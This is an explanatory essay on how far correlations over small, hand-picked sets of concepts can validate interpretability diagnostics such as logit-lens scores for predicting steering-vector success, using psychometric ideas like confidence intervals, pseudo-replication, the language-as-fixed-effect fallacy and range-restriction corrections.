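# Validating interpretability diagnostics on small, hand-picked sets of concepts

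## What an interpretability diagnostic claims and how it is checked

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, much of this work concerns concepts, which are properties such as "Europe versus Asia", positive sentiment or deception that a model seems to represent internally. Researchers want to read these concepts from a model's internal state, and often to change the model's behaviour by altering that state. Testing either one takes a lot of effort, and both work better for some concepts than for others. Researchers are therefore interested in diagnostics, which are scores they can compute easily from a model's internals to predict a result that takes more effort to observe.

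The usual evidence for a diagnostic is a correlation. A researcher picks some concepts, say two dozen, computes the score for each, runs the slower test on each, and finds a correlation of about 0.9 between the two. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers this kind of evidence for a score meant to predict whether practitioners can push a model towards a given concept. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether the same kind of push will work on deception in a model several times larger. Even with a correlation this high, the team can't tell whether to rely on the score without knowing how many concepts the researcher tried, how the researcher chose them, and what they have in common with deception.

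### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Given the prompt "Japan is located in", a good model gives "Asia" a high probability. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token of the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. Each layer adds its contribution to the total from the layers before it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Because the list has the same length at every layer, researchers can treat activations as points in a single 2,304-dimensional space and compare or edit them at any depth.

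If a model represents continents in a simple way, its activations at one layer form two clouds, one for prompts whose answer is "Europe" and one for prompts whose answer is "Asia". The arrow from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other is a direction that stands for the concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that meaningful concepts correspond to such directions. However, models pack many features into overlapping directions (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*), so an arrow estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other differences between the groups. For example, the European prompts might mention richer countries.

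Difference-of-means steering puts the arrow to use. In the standard form, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, the steering vector is

v = (mean activation over the Europe prompts) − (mean activation over the Asia prompts),

and steering replaces an activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. If someone adds v while the model processes "Japan is located in" and the probability of "Europe" rises, the vector has steered the model. Nothing in the recipe is specific to geography: *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Truthful" and "Deceptive" as another pair of prompts to contrast. But a concept does not come with one vector attached. The choice of example groups, the token position at which one reads the activations and the rule for scaling them all affect the direction that comes out, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

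A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers train it on labelled activations, here to tell Europe prompts from Asia prompts. A linear probe learns one weight for each dimension, takes the weighted sum and turns it into a probability. With thousands of dimensions, it can often find some boundary between two groups even if the later layers don't use that boundary. So an accurate probe does not by itself show that pushing the activations along the probe's direction would change the output.

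The logit lens needs no training. Every model ends with an output step that converts the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier activation, for example the one after layer 15, and shows which token would rank first if the model stopped there. Billa's diagnostic, A_lin, is the share of a concept's prompts for which the correct token ranks first at a given layer. The vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would score practically zero. A value of 0.5 at layer 22 would mean that the right continent already ranks first for half of the prompts at that layer. Billa compares concepts by their highest A_lin across the layers.

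Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct an activation from a large dictionary of learned features, only a few of which should be active at once. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. An encoder turns the activation x into feature strengths h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then produces the reconstruction x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity. With luck, one feature will be active only on European places. Someone still has to find and label that feature, and there is no list of a language model's true features to check the dictionary against.

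### The diagnostic and its criterion

A diagnostic's criterion is the outcome it should predict. In medicine, for example, measuring insulin sensitivity properly requires trained staff to infuse insulin and glucose into a patient's bloodstream, so cheaper formulas based on a fasting blood sample serve as substitutes. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, observe that researchers mostly judge these formulas by their correlation with the infusion method. In steering, a diagnostic saves computation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model generates the full text. Billa's score takes one run of the model per prompt plus a multiplication for each layer, whereas an exhaustive search for the best layer takes a full run for every layer.

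Steering diagnostics measure different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai use, among others, a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the difference vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. It is high when the Europe and Asia groups are compact and far apart. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measure how separate the groups are only along the steering direction. A_lin depends on whether the activations already point to the right word. A concept can therefore score high on one diagnostic and low on another, since two groups might be far apart along a direction that the output step ignores.

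The criterion varies just as much, although every study calls it steering success. Billa measures the rise in the probability of one target token. Bhattarai and Alhanai apply the vector at a range of strengths to multiple-choice questions, plot the gap between the scores of the desired and undesired answers against strength, and take the slope of the best-fitting line. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) has the steered model write freely, and a second language model rates the text from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: how well it incorporates the concept, how well it fits the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that mentions Europe in every line but makes no sense scores zero. Because a vector could do well on Billa's measure and fail on *AxBench*'s, a claim that some score predicts steerability applies only to the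 measure it was tested against.

The diagnostic and the criterion should also come from different data. If the same prompts supply both, a quirk of those prompts can raise both numbers. Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half for this or a similar reason. They build the vector and compute the diagnostic on one half, and measure steerability on the other.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

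Two correlation coefficients appear throughout this literature. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For diagnostic scores xᵢ and criterion scores yᵢ with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next 2, and so on, and tied scores each get the average of their ranks. ρ equals 1 whenever the criterion always rises with the diagnostic, even if the relationship isn't linear.

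In an invented example, five concepts have diagnostic scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and steering effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. Both measures rank the concepts in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is 1, but Pearson's r is about 0.87 because the relationship is not linear. If the two lowest-scoring concepts swap steering effects, ρ falls to 0.9. With only five concepts, a ρ of 0.9 means that one neighbouring pair is out of order.

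Pearson's r is sensitive to single extreme points. In the simulations in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, one far-off point raises r and barely moves ρ, but a group of far-off points raises both. Spearman's ρ does not measure the size of effects. If every steering effect in the example were divided by a hundred, ρ would stay at 1, though no concept would steer to a useful degree. This matters because practitioners tend to want a yes-or-no answer about whether steering will work. Billa advises them to expect negligible effects when A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and to regard steering as likely to work when the peak exceeds 0.1. These are claims about absolute levels, which a rank correlation alone cannot establish.

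### Concepts as examinees, concepts as test items

Psychologists have long checked tests this way. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) already called the pattern familiar in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The investigator tests a group of people, measures the criterion separately for each of them, and correlates the two sets of results. In their example, a worker's score on a block test may predict something the employer cares about, even though the employer does not care whether the worker can manipulate blocks. The study concerns predictive validity if the investigator measures the criterion some time after giving the test, and concurrent validity if the two happen at about the same time.

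To carry this pattern over to interpretability, one has to decide who the examinees are, and studies differ on that.

Billa's comparison across concepts pairs each concept's diagnostic score with its steering effect and computes the correlation over these pairs. "Europe versus Asia" gives one pair and "metal versus wood" gives another, so the sample size is the number of concepts. The 180 prompts Billa wrote for the continents make that one data point more precise but do not add a second. Counting layers can also make the sample look larger than it is. Bhattarai and Alhanai correlate over every combination of dataset and layer, which gives them far more points than their 38 datasets. But the layers of one model, run on one dataset, have much in common, so the relevant number for someone with a new concept is still 38.

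Other studies rank tools, using concepts as test items. Karvonen and colleagues compare more than 200 SAEs. For one of their scores, sparse probing, they take a concept such as sentiment, select the few SAE features whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and test how well a probe can classify new examples from those features alone. They average each SAE's score over concepts, and a developer might hope that this average predicts performance on a practical task, such as removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Wu and colleagues also rank steering methods by their average scores over sets of 500 concepts. More concepts make each average steadier, but the sample size for any correlation between two such scores is the number of SAEs or methods. Studies can also test whole models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument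 Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire scores with outside observers' ratings of their behaviour, with a sample size of 25.

| | Block test for job applicants | Diagnostic that ranks concepts | Diagnostic that ranks SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinees | Applicants | Concepts, such as Europe versus Asia | SAEs |
| Items | Block puzzles | Prompts about each concept | Test concepts, such as sentiment |
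| Score | Puzzles solved | Peak logit-lens accuracy | Average sparse-probing accuracy |
| What the score should predict | Performance in the job | Effect of steering | Success at removing knowledge |
| Sample size | Number of applicants | Number of concepts | Number of SAEs |

When concepts are the examinees, a small set makes the correlation uncertain, and a confidence interval would express that uncertainty. When concepts are the items, a different small set might rank the SAEs differently, even in a study of hundreds of SAEs.

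### The distance from the validation set to deception

The validation set is the set of concepts on which a researcher compares the diagnostic with the criterion. But the researcher wants to draw conclusions about a target universe, meaning all the concepts, prompts and models to which the result should apply. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the orderly way to link test items to a universe is to define the universe and then sample systematically within it. Billa instead constructed 25 contrasts to meet strict conditions: two answer classes, each a single token, with about 22 items per class and shared templates. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the corresponding question of whether AI evaluations in general cover the full scope of what they are claimed to measure or only a part that is easy to measure.

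The smallest generalization beyond the validation set is to a new concept of the same kind, such as "north versus south", with single-token answers and the same sort of prompts. If the original concepts were a random sample, readers could use ordinary statistics to judge how far to trust the correlation for the new concept. Because the concepts were hand-picked, readers also have to ask how they were chosen.

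The diagnostic may not even be defined for concepts of another kind, because A_lin requires a correct next token. A question about continents has one, such as "Asia", but deception and the refusal of a harmful request do not. Billa suggests several extensions, such as scoring only the first token of a longer answer or adding up the probability of all tokens that fit the concept. In a demonstration on refusal, Billa replaces A_lin with the separability of the two groups of activations. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) keeps the logit lens but counts a fixed family of refusal and compliance tokens. These may be sensible substitutes, but they are new diagnostics, and the correlation over continents and materials was measured with the old one. The criterion changes as well. It is easy to check whether the probability of "Europe" went up, but no single measurement settles whether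 a model has become less deceptive. Cronbach and Meehl reserved the term construct validity for situations like this, in which no available criterion is fully adequate and the investigator has to assemble indirect evidence.

A larger model may represent the same concept at a different relative depth or in a different form. Scoring can also differ between models. Billa's code expected a digit to be one token, but Mistral-7B splits it into two, so the scoring needed a correction. Billa proposes screening concepts on a small, fast model before using computation on the target model, and adds that the thresholds may need adjustment for larger models. Evidence for that proposal has to come from a comparison across models, with each model counted once regardless of how many concepts it is tested on.

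The safety team's question about deception in a larger model involves all of these steps together. Adding fifty more everyday contrasts to the validation set would help the team judge whether the diagnostic works for "north versus south", but would barely help them judge whether it works for deception or in the larger model.

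## What a correlation over a few concepts can show

Suppose a researcher draws concepts at random from the target universe, computes a diagnostic for each and measures how strongly each one steers. Researchers rarely build validation sets this way, but the assumption lets us calculate how much a small sample can show under the best conditions.

### The range of correlations that fit the data

In an invented example, the correlation is 0.90 over eight concepts. A second random draw of eight would give a different value, and the correlation over the whole universe might differ from both. Because r cannot exceed 1, the true value could lie much further below 0.90 than above it. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that removes most of this lopsidedness:

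z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

If the concepts are independent of one another and the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, the Fisher transform of the correlation, z = artanh(r), is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of concepts. For eight concepts and an r of 0.90, z is 1.47 and its standard deviation is 0.45. The range within 1.96 standard deviations of z is 0.60 to 2.35, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.53 to 0.98. Intervals built this way contain the true correlation in about 95% of random samples.

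The diagnostic would account for 28% of the variance in steering effects at the lower end of the interval and 96% at the upper end. A researcher with eight concepts can therefore be fairly sure that the diagnostic is related to steering, but not that the relationship is strong. With 25 concepts, the number in Billa's set, the same r of 0.90 would have an interval of 0.78 to 0.96.

### Predicting one new concept

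A practitioner usually wants to know how well one particular concept will steer, which is harder to estimate than the correlation. Even if the researcher knew the relationship exactly, individual concepts would still scatter around the line. A prediction interval covers both this scatter and the uncertainty about where the line runs. For a straight-line relationship with normal scatter, it extends on either side of the predicted value by

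t · s · √[(1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2)] · √[1 + 1/n + d²/(n − 1)].

Here s is the standard deviation of the steering effects, d is the number of standard deviations between the new concept's diagnostic score and the average score, and t is a multiplier that is larger for smaller samples (2.45 for eight concepts).

For r = 0.90, eight concepts and a new concept with an average score, the interval extends about 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. If the eight concepts raised the probability of the target word by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the prediction for the new concept is 0.30, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.54. The effect could therefore be barely noticeable or very strong. If the new concept scores one standard deviation above average, the prediction rises to 0.48 and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.74, which still includes the average effect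 of 0.30.

The diagnostic does help, because without it the interval around the average would be about twice as wide, at plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. Adding concepts narrows the diagnostic's interval only up to a point. With unlimited concepts and a true correlation of 0.90, it would still be plus or minus 0.85 standard deviations, because that much scatter remains around the line.

### Yes-or-no decisions

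To test a claim such as "steering will work whenever the diagnostic exceeds this threshold", a researcher has to count how often steering fails for concepts above the threshold, because a correlation does not give this failure rate.

Suppose the diagnostic approves ten randomly drawn concepts and steering works for all ten. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten successes out of ten are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Twenty successes out of twenty lower this limit to 14%. For n concepts with no failures, the limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 30% and 15% for these two cases. A single failure among the ten would raise the limit to 39%.

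These are upper limits, and the best guess is lower. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after ten successes the next approved concept has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, or about 8%. Which number matters depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone screening hundreds of everyday concepts can accept 8%, but a team that wants to rely on steering to suppress deception would probably use the 26%.

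Only concepts that the diagnostic approved count towards this limit. If 12 of a study's 25 concepts pass the threshold and steering works on all 12, the limit is 22%. The opposite verdict, that steering will not work, has a separate error rate, which has to be estimated from the concepts that the diagnostic rejected.

| Concepts | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.90 | Prediction for one new concept with an average score, in standard deviations | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures, if the diagnostic approved all of them |
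|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | ± 1.22 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | ± 1.12 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | ± 0.96 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 | ± 0.87 | 3% |

### A correlation that rests on one concept

Fisher's interval depends only on r and n, so for a given r it is the same whether all eight concepts follow the trend or one of them produces the whole correlation. For example, seven concepts with diagnostic scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and steering effects of 0.04, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order, have a correlation of exactly zero. Adding an eighth concept with a score and an effect of 0.21 raises Pearson's r to 0.90, but Spearman's ρ to only 0.33. Fisher's interval is again 0.53 to 0.98, although the data no longer look even roughly normal.

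Researchers can check for this by leaving out each concept in turn and recomputing r. In the example, r drops from 0.90 to zero when the eighth concept is left out. That concept may well be the only one that steers to a useful degree, so its result isn't necessarily an error. But the evidence still amounts to one case in which a high score and a strong effect occurred together.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

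These calculations all assume that the researcher chose the diagnostic in advance. In practice, people try several scores at several layers and keep what works. With eight concepts, a single useless score will exceed a correlation of 0.90 about once in 900 attempts, but the best of 100 independent useless scores will typically reach about 0.81. With 25 concepts, the best of 100 will typically reach a little under 0.5. Scores from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 100 combinations of score and layer amount to fewer than 100 independent attempts, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

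A threshold can also separate the concepts perfectly by chance. Suppose five of the eight concepts steer and three do not. A useless diagnostic has a 1 in 56 chance of ranking all five above the other three. With twenty independent, useless diagnostics, the chance that at least one does so is 30%.

Billa uses the highest A_lin across layers for every concept, without looking at the steering results, so this rule is part of the diagnostic's definition. A problem arises when a researcher chooses the layer with the highest correlation across concepts and then reports that correlation, because it will tend to be lower on new concepts.

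Readers can allow for selection if they know what else the researcher tried. Bhattarai and Alhanai report all four of their scores, including a weak one that estimates how many dimensions the differences between paired activations occupy. Its Pearson correlation with steerability was only 0.16 to 0.39 in their six models. A stronger safeguard is to choose the score, layer and threshold on one set of concepts and test them on another. Splitting each concept's prompts in half doesn't achieve this, because both halves contain the same concepts.

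### Counting one concept many times

Pseudo-replication means treating repeated measurements of one case as if they were separate cases. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) illustrate it with a comparison of two cat food recipes. Only seven cats took part, so many measurements came from the same animals. A standard test gives p = 0.09 against the hypothesis that the recipe makes no difference, but it is the wrong test for these repeated measurements.

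In interpretability, the cats are concepts. If a researcher measures eight concepts at each of 26 layers, a scatter plot has 208 points. Entering 208 into Fisher's formula shrinks the interval around 0.90 from 0.53–0.98 to 0.87–0.92. But the layers are not independent, so this interval is far too narrow. For an average, m measurements on each of k cases are worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent measurements, where c is the correlation between measurements of the same case. If c is 0.8, the 208 points are worth about ten. Bhattarai and Alhanai's dataset–layer pairs raise this issue: for one model they report a correlation of 0.77 with an interval of 0.72 to 0.82, whereas Fisher's formula with 38 independent datasets would give 0.60 to 0.87.

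Adding prompts for each concept has a similar limit. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, examine experiments in which every participant responds to every stimulus, such as a word or a photograph. Adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect, but typically only up to a ceiling that depends on the stimuli and may be low. Likewise, increasing the number of prompts to a million for each of eight concepts would barely reduce the uncertainty about a ninth.

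### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century. Suppose an experimenter times thirty students as they read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and the students read the nouns faster. The experimenter would usually average each student's times over the nouns and over the verbs, then test whether the difference would recur with new students. That test doesn't justify concluding that people read nouns faster than verbs, because it treats the forty words as fixed. The difference might vanish with another twenty nouns and twenty verbs.

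In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if the cases in the study are the only ones of interest, and random if they are a sample from a larger set. The experimenter analysed the words as fixed but drew a conclusion that required treating them as random.

Clark's remedy combines two tests. F₁ measures how consistent the difference is across students, F₂ how consistent it is across words, and

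min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 5, both exceed the threshold of roughly 4 for significance at the 5% level in such an experiment. Min F′ is only 3.1, so the experimenter could not claim that the result holds for new students and new words at once.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to see how much this matters. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that Clark's remedy, min F′, is very conservative when words differ little from one another, and so misses real effects.

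Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, object that psychologists applied the remedy too mechanically. As Schuurman (2011) summarises it, Clark's critique assumes that experimenters draw the words in each condition randomly and independently, but careful experimenters often match nouns and verbs on properties such as length, or rotate the same words through all conditions. In those cases, F₁ alone is good enough.

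This reply is sound when the worry is that one condition happened to get easier words. It partly applies to comparisons of SAEs. If every SAE is tested on the same concepts, none gets an easier set, but a different set could rank the SAEs differently. Matching doesn't help with a correlation across concepts, because there are no conditions to match and the differences between concepts are the object of study.

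Later work extended Clark's point beyond words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) discusses experiments that use photographs of particular people to measure attitudes towards Black and White Americans. It shows that ignoring the variation between photographs, or between participants, biases the results substantially. Its solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates both kinds of variation together, so Clark's two separate tests are unnecessary. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) applied a model of this type to brain imaging. Important effects came out much smaller than in the standard analysis, even though the studies had fairly many participants. The paper attributes this mainly to small stimulus sets, and points out that most researchers would doubt a comparison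 between two groups of five very different people but routinely accept one between equally small sets of stimuli.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) argues that a statistical model should treat as random everything the researchers mean to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. Psychologists state their hypotheses in general terms, but without these random effects their data support a much narrower conclusion than the one in the text. For a steering diagnostic, the random factors would include at least the concepts, the prompt templates and the models. An interval that allows only for variation between prompts would support a conclusion only about new prompts for the same concepts on the same model.

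Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reply that this programme cannot work because nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept. They also think it is unnecessary because science already has established ways to evaluate generality, including attempts to falsify a claim.

Their objection applies with some force to interpretability. There is no complete list of the concepts in a language model to sample from, and it's unclear whether "Europe versus Asia" and "France versus Japan" would be one entry or two. Researchers can partly get around this by choosing a smaller universe, such as all the entries in a published list of concepts, and sampling from that. Where they can't, they could follow the falsificationist approach by picking concepts on which the diagnostic seems most likely to fail, writing down their predictions and then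 checking them. One clear failure may be enough to refute a general claim, but such a test doesn't give a failure rate for untested concepts. If Lakens and colleagues are right that the universe can't be defined, a 95% interval for that universe has no clear meaning either.

### Why the intervals require random sampling

*Against statistical significance* (Koplenig, 2019) explains the logic of inference using the example of flowers in a rainforest. A botanist who samples them at random may, by chance, pick too many red ones with four petals and see a link between colour and petal number that doesn't exist in the forest as a whole. Statistics can quantify how probable this error is because the botanist knows how the flowers were sampled. If the botanist instead picks flowers beside the path, their difference from the rest of the forest is no longer due to chance, and its size can't be calculated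 from the sample.

In every interval above, too, 95% refers to repeated random draws. A researcher who hand-picks concepts tends to choose ones that are easy to put into prompts, have clear opposites and perhaps worked in earlier experiments. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes a similar freedom in psychology, where experimenters decide which items to include from a larger pool. Hand-picking can shift the correlation, for instance by making the concepts more or less varied than those in the universe. It can also make the concepts less independent, since someone who thinks of "hot versus cold" will easily think of "summer versus winter" next.

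At most, the interval for a hand-picked set shows how much the correlation would vary if the same researcher picked more concepts in the same way. Repeating the study on the same concepts doesn't show whether the result holds for others. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, describe research on the "risky shift", the finding that groups take riskier decisions than their members would alone. Almost all of it used a single set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

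Hand-picked concepts can still be informative. If the relationship between diagnostic and criterion is strong and similar for every kind of concept, any selection will show it. But that is an additional assumption, and eight similar contrasts cannot test it. Researchers would get better evidence for it by measuring the correlation separately in very different groups of concepts, such as places, writing styles and refusals, and finding it about equally high in each.

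## How the choice of concepts raises or lowers a correlation

A hand-picked set of concepts can be more or less varied than the target universe, which changes the correlation even if the diagnostic works equally well for every concept. Psychologists have known about this effect since the early twentieth century from tests used to choose employees and students. They have a formula to correct for it, but using it requires knowing how much scores vary in the universe.

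### Tests checked only on the people who passed them

Suppose an employer tests 200 applicants, hires the 100 with the highest scores, and a year later compares those scores with job performance. The other 100 applicants have no job performance to measure. Since everyone hired scored fairly high, their scores differ little, and factors outside the test, such as motivation and luck, account for a larger share of the differences in performance. This effect, called range restriction, makes the correlation among the people hired lower than it would have been among all 200. The employer uses the test to choose among applicants, so the correlation among all applicants is the relevant one.

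*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that more than half a century ago the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the students who were admitted.

If an interpretability researcher tests a diagnostic only on concepts that steered well in earlier work, those concepts will probably all have high scores, the correlation will be low, and the researcher may discard a useful diagnostic. A researcher who instead combines well-known successes with well-known failures gets range enhancement, and the correlation will be higher than in the full universe of concepts.

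### Thorndike's correction

The standard formula for range restriction is known as Thorndike's Case 2, after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

r_c = uR / √[1 + R²(u² − 1)].

R is the observed correlation, r_c is the estimate for the universe, and u is the standard deviation of the diagnostic in the universe divided by its standard deviation in the validation set. Restriction gives a u above 1 and enhancement a u below 1. (Personnel psychologists usually write this ratio as U and use u for its inverse, so one has to convert some of their figures.)

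The formula follows from a simple picture. Suppose steering effects scatter around a straight line, and both the slope and the scatter are the same in the validation set and in the universe. The variance that the diagnostic explains is then proportional to the variance of its scores, while the unexplained variance stays constant. The ratio of explained to unexplained variance is R²/(1 − R²), so

r_c²/(1 − r_c²) = u² · R²/(1 − R²).

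Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40 and the chosen concepts' scores have half the standard deviation of scores in the universe, so that u = 2. The ratio of explained to unexplained variance is 0.16/0.84, or 0.19. Multiplying it by u² = 4 gives 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 across the universe, so a diagnostic that looked mediocre would be fairly good.

If the observed correlation is 0.90 in a validation set of clear successes and clear failures, and the scores in that set vary twice as much as those in the universe, then u = 0.5. The ratio falls from 4.26 to 1.07, and the correlation falls to 0.72. The diagnostic explains 81% of the variance in the validation set but only 52% in the universe.

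These calculations are valid only if the relationship is a straight line over the whole range, including scores that do not occur in the validation set. The scatter around the line must also be the same at every score, and the researcher must have selected concepts by their diagnostic scores alone. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of validity claims for admission tests, argues that corrected correlations are untrustworthy until someone tests such assumptions, because violations can bias them upwards. *The academic wanderer* (2021), which applies Thorndike's formulas to data on scientists' careers, argues that corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones under many violations. Both can be right, since a correction can help on average and still mislead in a particular case. For steering, the assumption of equal scatter is doubtful, because concepts with a diagnostic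 score near zero mostly have effects near zero, whereas effects at higher scores can vary more.

The formula also applies only to Pearson's r, while Billa's main result across concepts is a Spearman correlation. Spearman's correlation also depends on which items are included. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) tests programs that predict how listeners will rate audio quality, and splits the recordings into two or four groups by their ratings. Both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations within the groups differ markedly from those for all recordings. But without ties, the standard deviation of ranks depends only on the number of concepts, so u cannot be calculated from ranks.

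### When something other than the score drives the selection

Researchers usually choose concepts before they compute the diagnostic, so they can't select on it directly. They may instead prefer concepts that fit easily into a short prompt with a one-word answer. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes the equivalent in admissions, known as Thorndike's Case 3, where a school selects applicants on a third variable that is correlated with the test, the outcome or both.

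Indirect selection usually reduces the spread of scores much less than direct selection. If a researcher kept the half of the concepts with the highest diagnostic scores, the standard deviation would fall by about 40%, giving a u of roughly 1.7. If the researcher instead kept the half that is easiest to put into prompts, and ease correlated at 0.5 with the diagnostic, the standard deviation would fall by 8%, giving a u of 1.09.

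The correlation can still change a lot. Suppose the diagnostic and the steering effect have a correlation of 0.50 in the universe, and each has a correlation of 0.70 with ease. Among the easier half of concepts, the correlation between diagnostic and steering drops to 0.27. Case 2 would raise this only to 0.32, because it does not account for the separate link between ease and steering. The Case 3 formula does:

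r_c = [R_xy + R_xz R_yz(u_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + R_xz²(u_z² − 1)] · [1 + R_yz²(u_z² − 1)]}.

Here x is the diagnostic, y is the steering effect and z is the ease. Each R is a correlation in the validation set, and u_z is the ratio of standard deviations for ease. The formula recovers the correct value of 0.50, but to use it, the researcher would need to score every concept numerically for ease and know how ease varies in the universe of concepts.

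More recent methods try to avoid measuring the third variable. In *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Le and Schmidt (2006) found in simulations that a procedure designed for indirect selection was more accurate than Case 2. A later method, Case V, is among the most accurate, but Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* that researchers struggle to apply it because it requires the range restriction ratio of the criterion. For steering, researchers would need to know how much steering effects vary across the universe of concepts, which takes the same experiments that the diagnostic is supposed to make unnecessary.

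### Clear successes and clear failures

Psychologists call it an extreme-groups design when a researcher studies only cases with very high or very low scores. Suppose the diagnostic and steering effect are both normally distributed and again have a correlation of 0.50 in the universe. The correlation would be about 0.62 among concepts in the top and bottom quarters of diagnostic scores, and about 0.72 among those in the top and bottom tenths.

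Testing only concepts with extreme diagnostic scores can be sensible when steering experiments take a lot of work. Extreme concepts make it easier to detect whether there is any relationship, and the slope of the fitted line stays correct as long as the relationship is linear. But the correlation no longer describes ordinary concepts, and the researcher can't check whether the relationship is linear between the extremes.

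If scores are normally distributed, a u of 0.5 would require concepts from about the top and bottom 6%. Less extreme picks are enough if high scores are rare. Suppose a diagnostic takes only two values, high and low, and one concept in 15 scores high. A validation set with equal numbers of both would have twice the standard deviation of the universe, so u would again be 0.5. Someone who wanted a balanced set could get this much enhancement without looking for extremes.

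Researchers may also select on the outcome, for example by choosing concepts they remember steering well or poorly. If they take the top and bottom tenths of steering effects, the correlation also rises from 0.50 to 0.72. But the standard deviation of the diagnostic rises by only 25%, so u is 0.80, and Thorndike's Case 2 lowers the correlation only to 0.64, not to the correct 0.50. The slope is also too steep. A diagnostic score one standard deviation higher goes with a steering effect half a standard deviation higher in the universe, but a full standard deviation higher in the selected set, so predictions for new concepts would be far too extreme.

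Keeping only the successes lowers the correlation. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) simulates a graduate school that admits everyone and identifies the most successful students afterwards. Selecting on success restricts the range just as selecting on test scores does. The paper concludes that the correlations depend as much on the selection process as on any causal link between students' characteristics and their performance. A similar effect may have contributed to a result in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where a weak correlation between the interpretability of SAEs and their steering scores vanished after features that steer well were selected.

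A floor effect can produce a high correlation even when no one deliberately selects extreme concepts. For example, 12 of 20 concepts might score exactly zero on both the diagnostic and the steering effect. The other eight might have an average diagnostic score of 0.4 and an average effect of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each and no correlation between the two. Over all 20 concepts, Pearson's r is 0.87. If the eight concepts' ranks are also uncorrelated, Spearman's ρ is 0.92, but ρ would drop to about 0.72 if the 12 low concepts had tiny, random values instead of exact zeros.

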